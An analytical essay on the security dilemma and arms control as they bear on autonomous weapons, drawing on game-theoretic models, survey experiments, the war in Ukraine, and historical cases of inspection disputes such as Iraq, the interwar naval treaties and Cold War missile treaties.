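An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd divided states into only two kinds, greedy ones and security seekers. As Baliga and Sjöström point out, security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. The result therefore depends on states having many degrees of reluctance to arm between these two extremes. That seems realistic, since governments differ widely in their funds, engineering staff and scruples. The assumption that officials would reason through eight steps is less realistic, but even those who stopped after three would put the chance that the rival arms at 27%.

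### Why talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments talk before choosing whether to arm. This is "cheap talk", meaning that it does not directly affect their payoffs and binds neither of them. They count an arms control treaty as cheap talk if no court can enforce it. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful, so one would expect such talk to be useless.

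Their solution depends on the governments with middling costs, which they call "fairly tough". These mainly want to do whatever the other side does, so they value knowing its plans, and they send an aggressive message. "Normal" governments, which have high costs, send a conciliatory message. "Very tough" governments also send a conciliatory message, because they plan to arm anyway and want their rival to stay unarmed. If both messages are aggressive, both governments are only fairly tough and can safely hold back. If one is aggressive and the other conciliatory, both arm. If both are conciliatory, normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm.

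A conciliatory message therefore does not prove that its sender is peaceful, but it still works because the fairly tough governments do not send it. Without these intermediate cases, fear cannot spread from the very tough governments to the normal ones. If very tough governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero, though a normal government occasionally trusts a very tough one and is worse off for it.

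Britain tried something like the conciliatory strategy in 1912, hoping that friendly talks could avert a battleship race with Germany. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took an aggressive line and the race went on. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963.

Real diplomats would probably struggle to reproduce the scheme, in which two threatening messages lead to peace and one leads to an arms race. The scheme also fails if striking first, or being the only side to arm, brings a large advantage. The game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk cannot change either side's best choice. Still, the model gives a reason to keep discussing autonomous weapons even when nobody can enforce the outcome.

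### Reassure or deter?

A government that suspects cheating also has to decide how to respond. Jervis set out two opposing answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which MIT Seminar XXI's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025) summarises. Under the spiral model, which many historians apply to the First World War, governments should reassure a frightened rival and avoid overreacting. The deterrence model assumes that some states want to expand and will keep going until others stop them, with the Second World War as the usual example. Under this model, governments should react strongly to every transgression.

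If satellites showed a rival testing drones in a way that might break an agreed limit, followers of the spiral model would ask for an explanation and delay their own tests, while followers of the deterrence model would announce a larger programme. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models cause wars by choosing policies that they wrongly expect to win compliance. The right choice depends on whether the rival is frightened or greedy.

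The effect of a threat may depend on more than the opponent's motives. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back down. The same threat could therefore deter a rival armed with one kind of weapon but start a spiral of escalation with a rival armed with another.

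An alarm about a fast-moving weapon leaves little time for careful thought, and people under pressure seem to lean towards deterrence. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials in the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and shows of resolve, while careful thought favours diplomacy.

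### Testing the theory on people

In 2016, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for the security dilemma in public opinion by running parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, with one scenario set in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. Abbe reports that respondents in both countries saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as aggressive. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

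The researchers also tested the remedy Herz would have recommended, asking some respondents to consider the other side's perspective first. This made Americans more willing to answer de-escalation with de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they read an American concession as weakness. Considering a rival's perspective may not calm people who already expect the rival to be hostile.

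The share of Americans who called China an enemy later rose to a peak of 42% in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result from existing surveys and experiments in the two countries. It finds that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation, although nationalism predicts hawkish views more consistently.

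It may matter whether both sides try to take the other's perspective. Abbe describes a Canadian experiment in which pairs played several rounds of a simulated arms race. When both players were good at perspective-taking, they reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains. When only one was, that player mostly won more for himself.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed people in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive arms, trade ties, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

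A lead in military AI might not make a government feel secure enough to accept limits. In experiments described in *The Damocles Delusion*, Chinese and American respondents who imagined leading a powerful country found a neighbour's weapons programme more threatening than did those who imagined leading a weak one.

Most of these studies measure opinions, with nothing at stake for respondents. *War or Peace?* (2017) used a game with real incentives, in which two players could each attack the other pre-emptively. The players were 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. Students playing for small stakes are very different from defence officials, but the result suggests that a rival's nationality alone can prompt a first strike.

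### What people think of autonomous weapons when rivals build them

*Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that 62% of respondents in a 28-country Ipsos survey in December 2020 opposed the use of autonomous weapons, while 21% supported it and 17% were unsure.

Public opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people hear that rivals are developing them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz presented Americans with different circumstances in which their country might use such weapons. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he later said that people's moral qualms went away once they learned that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

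His experiment built on a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, which found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons. Carpenter objected to his conclusions in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). But the two findings are compatible. People can dislike a weapon and still want it if they think the other side has it, which is the preference of a player in a stag hunt.

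A newer study, *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when they learned that rivals or allies were developing them. An ally's weapons pose little threat, so fear cannot easily explain why learning about allies raised support. Some respondents may have concluded that the weapons were becoming normal, or that their country should not fall behind anyone.

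The type of enemy also seems to matter little. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using autonomous weapons did not change significantly when the opponent was an aggressive state rather than a terrorist group. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, in similar ways across the four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. A rival's possession of autonomous weapons may therefore influence people more than its character does, though no single experiment has compared the two directly.

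Officials, not members of the public, decide whether to build weapons, but there is only weak evidence that they think more coolly than the public does. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between them. Working in groups does not seem to help either. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), which Kertzer wrote with three colleagues, found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. The study concerned resolve rather than honesty, but a committee that held to a first impression that a rival was dishonest would be little reassured by years of apparent compliance.

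### When suspicion is right or convenient

Sometimes the rival really is cheating. Baliga and Sjöström give Nazi Germany as an example of a very tough government posing as a peaceful one. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% the size of Britain's. The British worried that they could not measure Hitler's real strength but thought the risk worth taking. More suspicion would have served them better, because Hitler signed agreements that he did not intend to respect. In 1940 Joseph Goebbels boasted that Germany had kept its enemies "in the dark" about its goals until it was well armed.

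A government may be reasonable to arm on a suspicion that turns out to be false. With the payoffs behind the 86% threshold, it loses 6 if it trusts a rival that then arms, but only 1 if it arms needlessly against an honest rival. A government that arms each time its suspicion is 20% will be wrong four times out of five, but will still do better on average than if it had trusted every time.

Officials may also voice suspicion because it is useful to them. An air force that wants autonomous drones will find it easier to get money for them by pointing to a foreign programme than by saying that it likes the technology. Career concerns can also encourage officials to voice suspicion. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found diverse views, but many participants described "hawkflation"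 or groupthink, and about a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. If doves keep quiet, a leader may hear more suspicion than the advisers privately feel.

Advisers can change policy by what they emphasise. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Kertzer and three colleagues studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents made more conflictual choices as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the presidents' own leanings. The hawks may still have been sincere, and some were surely right about Soviet intentions.

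One way to tell whether a government really fears cheating or is using the accusation as an excuse is to watch how it reacts to better evidence. If it fears cheating, it should become more willing to accept limits as monitoring improves and years pass without a detected violation, whereas a government that simply wants the weapon will keep finding new objections. This test can mislead, because a government that sincerely fears its rival may still refuse inspections that would reassure it if they would also expose its own forces.

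## How the character of autonomous weapons changes the dilemma

A government can tolerate a good deal of suspicion about a weapon that takes years to build and is easy to defend against. If its rival has cheated, it still has time to catch up. Autonomous weapons could leave the government much less time, depending on the type.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis distinguishes four situations by combining two variables. The first is how easy attack is relative to defence (the offence-defence balance), and the second is how easily observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

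The balance between offence and defence affects arms races by determining how much a state must spend to offset its rival's forces. Suppose a state can offset every $100 million its rival spends on forces that could attack by spending $60 million on defence. If the rival reacts in the same proportion, it adds $36 million, and the race levels off at a combined total of $250 million. If offsetting $100 million takes $120 million instead, each reaction is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. In a crisis, the balance also determines whether a state would do better to strike first with its existing forces or to wait.

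| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often find force levels that are safe for both |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; purchases of offensive arms give warning | Doubly stable |

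Jervis thought that the top right of the table fitted most periods of history, since attackers usually have to cross open ground while defenders shoot from cover. Europe before 1914 came closer to the top left, largely because governments had wrongly concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that attack would win. They therefore hurried to mobilise first, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Defence ministries could make the same mistake if they overrate drone swarms as a weapon of attack.

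### Four types of autonomous weapon

Anti-missile guns come closest to the doubly stable case. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes a system on an armoured vehicle that detects an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and fires at it before the crew know about it. The Aegis combat system on American warships has a setting called Auto-Special, in which it shoots down incoming warheads according to programmed rules. Neither system can seize territory. But Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that some defensive systems also automatically target the source of incoming fire, which makes them partly offensive. Missile defences can also help an attacker by letting its ships sail closer to an enemy's coast.

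Loitering munitions are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Israel's Harpy could destroy radars to clear a path for bombers, but an invaded country could also use it against the radars that protect the invader's army. An observer who knows how many Harpies a country owns therefore learns little about its intentions.

Swarms of small drones are just as ambiguous, and they may favour attackers more than the other types do. They can attack from many directions at once and overwhelm defences designed for a few aircraft. In 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which fighter jets can release in flight. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to give an advantage to whoever attacks first, although defenders can use swarms too.

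How much an uncrewed vessel worsens the security dilemma depends more on its mission than on its design. Jervis noted that missile submarines hardly threaten one another, so two countries can each build as many as they like without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Vessels that track submarines would remove that safety. A peaceful government could show its intentions by not building them, but its navy may need them to hunt submarines that attack its shipping. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent, because the drones carry little power and communicate poorly under water.

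### Speed and the fear of surprise attack

Remote control delays a weapon's response. Suppose two armed drones meet, and one fires within half a second while the other waits three seconds for its operator. The supervised drone will usually lose, so its owner has a strong reason to let it fire by itself. Once both sides have done this, neither has a speed advantage and both have less control. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

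Speed can also make starting a war attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival attacked first, 80 if it attacked first, and nothing if there were no war. Attacking is the better choice only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 80%. Now suppose a fast swarm could destroy most of the enemy's drones before they took off, so that the government would lose only 30 by attacking first. The threshold falls to 30%. The rival can work this out, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

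Doubt about the weapons may keep governments from striking first. *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz 2019), as summarised in *Article Review 137* (Grauer 2020), argues that speed could reward a first strike but that leaders may not trust their own weapons to work. They also cannot know how an adversary has programmed its weapons to respond. In the example, such doubts raise the expected losses from attacking first and push the threshold back up. But Horowitz has since warned that people often trust a new technology more than it deserves in its early years. Leaders might therefore have the fewest doubts when the weapons are least reliable.

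The most serious risk is that a government that feared losing a conventional war within hours might prepare to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, or give commanders advance permission to fire them. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that emerging technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which would give states a reason to strike pre-emptively. Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems, or the antennas and sensors that support them.

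On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers with small drones launched from lorries deep inside Russia. People steered the drones for at least part of the flight, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the attack showed that cheap drones can reach such targets.

Horowitz also gives reasons to think others exaggerate the nuclear danger. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders rarely want to limit their own choices about nuclear use. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. He expects a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate to matter most, because states that doubt their forces would survive an attack will take more risks with automation. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

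### Opposing systems that nobody has tested together

Even if neither government wants to strike first, their weapons may start fighting. Each side can test its swarm against a mock enemy, but not against the rival's software, which is secret. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each with software that must evade or counter-attack within a fraction of a second. One swarm's software might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or react to an unexpected turn by the other swarm.

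Two automated systems can produce an absurd result even when each follows reasonable rules. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon climbed to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. If one program always charges 27% more than its competitor and the other always charges slightly less than the first, the price rises by about a quarter in every round. Opposing drone swarms could get into a similar loop if one moves closer whenever it loses sight of the other, and the other treats an approaching swarm as the start of an attack.

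During the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, circuit breakers suspended high-speed trading and prevented further damage. Financial regulators can impose such a pause on every trader, but no authority can impose one on rival armies. In the Cold War, people who received false warnings of nuclear attack usually had at least ten minutes to check them.

A clash between machines need not lead to war, however. If two swarms destroy each other over empty sea, nobody dies, and both governments may prefer to call it a malfunction. War is more likely if the weapons kill people, or if leaders have to respond before they know what happened. Such a clash requires both rivals to have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer concede.

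### Breakout by software

Altmann and Sauer suggest that turning a supervised drone into an autonomous one could take no more than ticking a box on a screen, a change that inspectors would struggle to detect.

An army with 10,000 drones and 500 operators, each guiding one drone at a time, can attack with only 500 drones at once. If it installs software that lets the drones choose their own targets, it could in principle attack with all 10,000 that same day. A navy that wanted twenty times as many warships would need decades, and its rivals would see the shipyards by satellite. A government that wrongly trusted its rival could therefore face a much larger force before it had time to respond, so governments need to be more confident in their rivals before they accept limits.

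In practice, the army might not gain so much. Software that has never chosen targets in combat may choose badly, and 10,000 drones still need launch crews and working batteries. The victim may also have supervised drones that it can convert just as quickly, but only if it has prepared the software in advance. Each state therefore has a reason to keep autonomous functions ready as a hedge while promising not to use them.

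A lead in software for autonomous weapons may not last. Anyone who steals a program can copy it at almost no cost, and much of the hardware comes from civilian markets. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing remotely controlled armed drones could obtain some autonomous capability. The number of such countries rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. The more countries that could obtain it, the more potential violators of international controls a government has to worry about.

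### Is there an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with the usual 4% to 5%. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. That estimate is now old, and spending may also be a poor test for autonomous weapons, since a software update can change what a drone does without costing much.

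Scharre still sees a security dilemma. He shares the worry about speed and, like Klare, thinks that fear of falling behind could lead militaries to skimp on testing. Schedule pressure can have the same effect even without a race. Under such pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members in April 2000. A military that hurried an autonomous weapon into service might discover its faults during a crisis. Scharre advises governments not to talk of an AI arms race, because such talk encourages rivals to hurry.

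*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) uses a model from the Dutch research institute TNO to simulate when an arms race would start between two fictitious countries. The leading power has a larger economy and better technology, while the rising power's economy usually grows faster. Each country watches the other's stock of autonomous systems, misjudges it by up to 25%, and adjusts its own stock after a delay. The leading power generally needs more operators per system, which represents its stricter ethical standards.

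Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with different inputs, simulating 30 years each time. They counted an arms race whenever a country's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years. Around 40% of the runs produced one, although the paper's abstract says that most did. Races were more likely when both countries reacted quickly to each other. The rising power finished with the stronger autonomous forces in 74% of the races, but in only half of the runs without a race.

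Another set of runs capped autonomy, so that a machine could suggest an action but needed human approval to carry it out. Races fell to 29% of runs, but the leading power won only 12% of them, down from 26%. The cap shifted the competition from quality to quantity, which suited the rising power. A leading power that believed these results would have a reason to refuse the cap even if it expected everyone to comply.

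The inputs include many unlikely combinations, so the percentages are not forecasts. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, reports that in two-thirds of the races at least one country spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence. Only about one in six of the less extreme runs produced a race. The model also leaves out diplomacy, alliances and war. It does not distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, so it cannot test Jervis's theory.

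### Jamming and cheap drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has done more than the need for fast reactions to push both armies towards autonomy. Small attack drones normally send video to an operator by radio, and both sides jam these signals heavily. The link often fails close to the target, when the operator needs it most. By 2025, both sides were using drones that could lock on to a target the operator had picked and fly the last stretch alone.

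Such a drone is not fully autonomous, because a person still chooses the target. But it already carries a camera and a processor that can recognise objects, so making it fully autonomous is largely a matter of software. Jammers are among the most defensive kinds of military equipment, yet each side's jammers gave the other a reason to rely less on its drone operators.

Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets a person stay in control until impact, so jamming makes autonomy attractive but not inevitable. The autonomous functions were also modest, since following one chosen vehicle over a short distance is much easier than searching a battlefield full of wrecks, decoys and civilians.

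The war also gives some support to the argument that cheap drones favour defenders. Drones can easily spot and destroy troops and vehicles that gather for an assault, while defenders can stay under cover. Both armies used enormous numbers of drones, and the front moved slowly from 2023 through 2025, though minefields, artillery and shortages of soldiers also slowed it. But long-range drones let both countries strike far behind the front, where defenders had a much larger area to protect.

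The balance between attack and defense may also change as the number of drones grows. Grauer describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which investment in cyber weapons by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. Drone swarms could follow the same pattern, since a defender with few drones has to leave gaps that a defender with many can fill. If so, a treaty that kept swarms small could hold both sides at the stage that favors attack, so even a government that wanted only security might have a reason to refuse it.

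## Why states refuse the inspections that would expose cheating

Rival states rarely agree to inspections, even though inspections could clear an honest state of suspicion and spare both sides an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot explain this by itself, because a state can make its compliance visible by giving inspectors enough access. They blame a "transparency-security trade-off", in which monitoring good enough to expose cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the inspectors' side in a war.

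### Deals without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model bargaining between two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state makes an offer, and the other state decides whether to invest secretly in a new weapon. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once because the newly armed state wants to use its weapon to demand better terms. If the investment fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. It can then respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in return, all of which the model treats as costly conflict.

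Suppose first that the monitoring state has no inspectors and relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right-hand side is what the arming state expects to gain from one period of cheating. W is the value of its position once it has the new weapon, V is its value if the deal collapses before then, and δ is again the weight the state gives to the next period.

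The left-hand side is what the arming state expects to lose. S is the surplus from the deal, or how much better off the two states are together with it than without it. This is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for restraint. The arming state forfeits the reward if its investment succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the investment fails and the other side detects it. The probability of one or the other is λ + τ(1 − λ).

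If δ = 0.95, S = 4, k = 0.2, W − V = 8 and one period's work has a 20% chance of producing the weapon, cheating brings an expected gain of 1.32. The chance of detection must then reach 18% a period to deter it. If the chance of success rises to 40%, the gain rises to 2.84 and the chance of detection must reach 58% a period. A country with better engineers therefore needs closer monitoring, even if its intentions are no worse.

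Treaties also need more monitoring when cheating would make more difference. A treaty that allows each side a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden bombs matter less when each side already has a hundred.

Inspections can detect cheating that spies and satellites miss. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Even if a rival could arm quickly and the monitoring state could respond only slowly, perfect monitoring would let that state see the cheating begin. It would then respond no more slowly than it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing.

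This argument would not apply to a state that had dismantled its own factories under the treaty, because that state would respond more slowly than before. The model also assumes that a state can arm only a little in each period, which may not be true of a weapon that needs only a software update.

### When inspections help the inspector

Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles will also see how it is guarded and what condition the equipment is in. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that a host can control where inspectors go and even confiscate their notes, but cannot control what they remember. Sometimes the evidence of compliance is itself secret, as when a state that reveals where its bases are so that others can check them also shows its rivals where to attack.

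Inspections therefore have to be safe as well as informative. They must not improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. In the model, the deal must be valuable enough both to keep the monitoring state from attacking with the help of what its inspectors saw and to keep the arming state from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm.

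Suppose the chance of success is still 40%. At δ = 0.95, the issues in dispute are worth 20 in total over time. Suppose also that without inspections, conflict is worth 10 to the monitoring state and 6 to the arming state, and that the new weapon would raise the arming state's value to 14. S and W − V are then the same as before. The deal fails if inspections raise the monitoring state's value of conflict above about 11.

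Suppose also that spies and satellites alone would detect 30% of attempts, and that every 10 percentage points inspections add to that rate shift 0.1 of the value of conflict from the arming state to the monitoring state. Any detection rate from about 63% upwards then supports a deal. The minimum is above 58% because a state weakened by inspections gains more from a new weapon. But if every 10 points shift 0.5, the arming state would cheat at detection rates below 58%, and the monitoring state would rather exploit its knowledge at rates above 50%. No level of openness would then support a deal, although both states would be better off with one.

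The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Small weapons that a state can build quickly or pass off as civilian goods need more intrusive inspections. Many military drones look like civilian ones, as *Dual Use Deception* notes, whereas battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships.

Whether a state accepts inspections also depends on what else the inspectors would see. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and often civilian, but a state could assemble the bombs at any of dozens of military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from inspections than one whose government hides the condition of its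 army and economy.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Security Council resolution ordered Iraq to declare its weapons of mass destruction and accept inspections. The Arms Control Association explains that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003, largely to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

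Washington could not have relied on its own intelligence. Iraq had concealed how close it was to a nuclear weapon before 1991, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. It still had the scientists to start again. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons, but they based this almost entirely on presumption. The lack of evidence did not reassure them, because Iraq was good at hiding things.

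Thorough inspections could have shown whether Iraq still had weapons programmes. After the invasion, American-led investigators established that the programmes had ended, and they did so at modest cost and during an insurgency. But before the war, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

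The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss how inspections threatened the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

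Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. That conclusion is probably too strong. Saddam and his advisers also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, in which case even harmless inspections would have gained them little. Coe and Vaynman are more convincing when they reject the popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. They say no evidence supports it.

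### Ships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The great powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, but they never agreed to limit armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspections and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. A navy could exceed the tonnage limit slightly without anyone noticing, but a small excess made little military difference.

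Air forces were hard to count because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Armies were hard to count too, because conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men who looked like civilians. Inspections could have helped, as the Allies knew from supervising Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and France insisted on them. But Britain refused inspections of its own forces because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

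In the model, the inspecting state exploits what it learns. Britain's fear does not quite fit this. British ministers worried less about a French attack than about France discovering that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines, which is closer to the model.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support in the conference records or the internal British and American discussions for the idea that the governments limited battleships because they considered them offensive. That explanation would fit Jervis's theory better. Delegates did debate which weapons were offensive, but each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

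### Counting missiles in the Cold War

In 1951 a CIA report on disarmament described the same trade-off. More thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The report concluded that the Soviet Union stood to "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research. The United States would learn more than the Soviet Union about general conditions in the other country, because Soviet society was so closed.

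The Soviet Union usually refused inspections, but it did not object to them on principle. It accepted them under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which did not put its military secrets elsewhere at risk.

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too, because they might reveal how American warheads worked. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to spy satellites, which let each side monitor the other.

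The comparison has two weaknesses. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, so the technology was not new in 1972, although the pictures were better and more plentiful by then. And as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers, which gave it reason to refuse even harmless inspections. The SALT I negotiators' switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers is better evidence, because Soviet inferiority in 1964 does not explain it. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

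The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which later collapsed, eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify compliance because the missiles were on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore demanded inspections of any site at any time, but the Soviet Union refused.

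American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Critics called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

Between 1985 and 1987 the negotiators found a narrower solution, which included continuous monitoring at the gates of one missile plant on each side. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without opening the canister. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the system good enough. Soviet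 officials later complained that the scanner had collected images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff warned that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than the country from attack. Inspections would also help Mikhail Gorbachev supervise his own military.

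This fits the theory, but the causation could run the other way. Gorbachev badly wanted an agreement, and that may have led him to decide that inspections were safe.

### How much arming the trade-off explains

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the rivalries rather than how much arming the trade-off caused. The United States and the Soviet Union would have spent heavily even if every inspection proposal had succeeded, since most proposals covered only a few types of weapon.

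Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state. They found the trade-off in all of them, which suggests that it is common but doesn't show how often it was the reason a deal failed. To learn that, researchers would need to list all serious proposals, including those that failed for other reasons, and judge the dangers of inspection in each one without knowing its outcome.

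One rival explanation is that domestic hawks block treaties. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections were harmless, a president could satisfy the hawks by demanding as many as they wanted. This answer holds for hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but better inspections would not win over those who oppose any constraint on national power. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) argues that these "unilateralists" have deliberately tried to erode the knowledge, expertise and political support that arms control needs in the United States.

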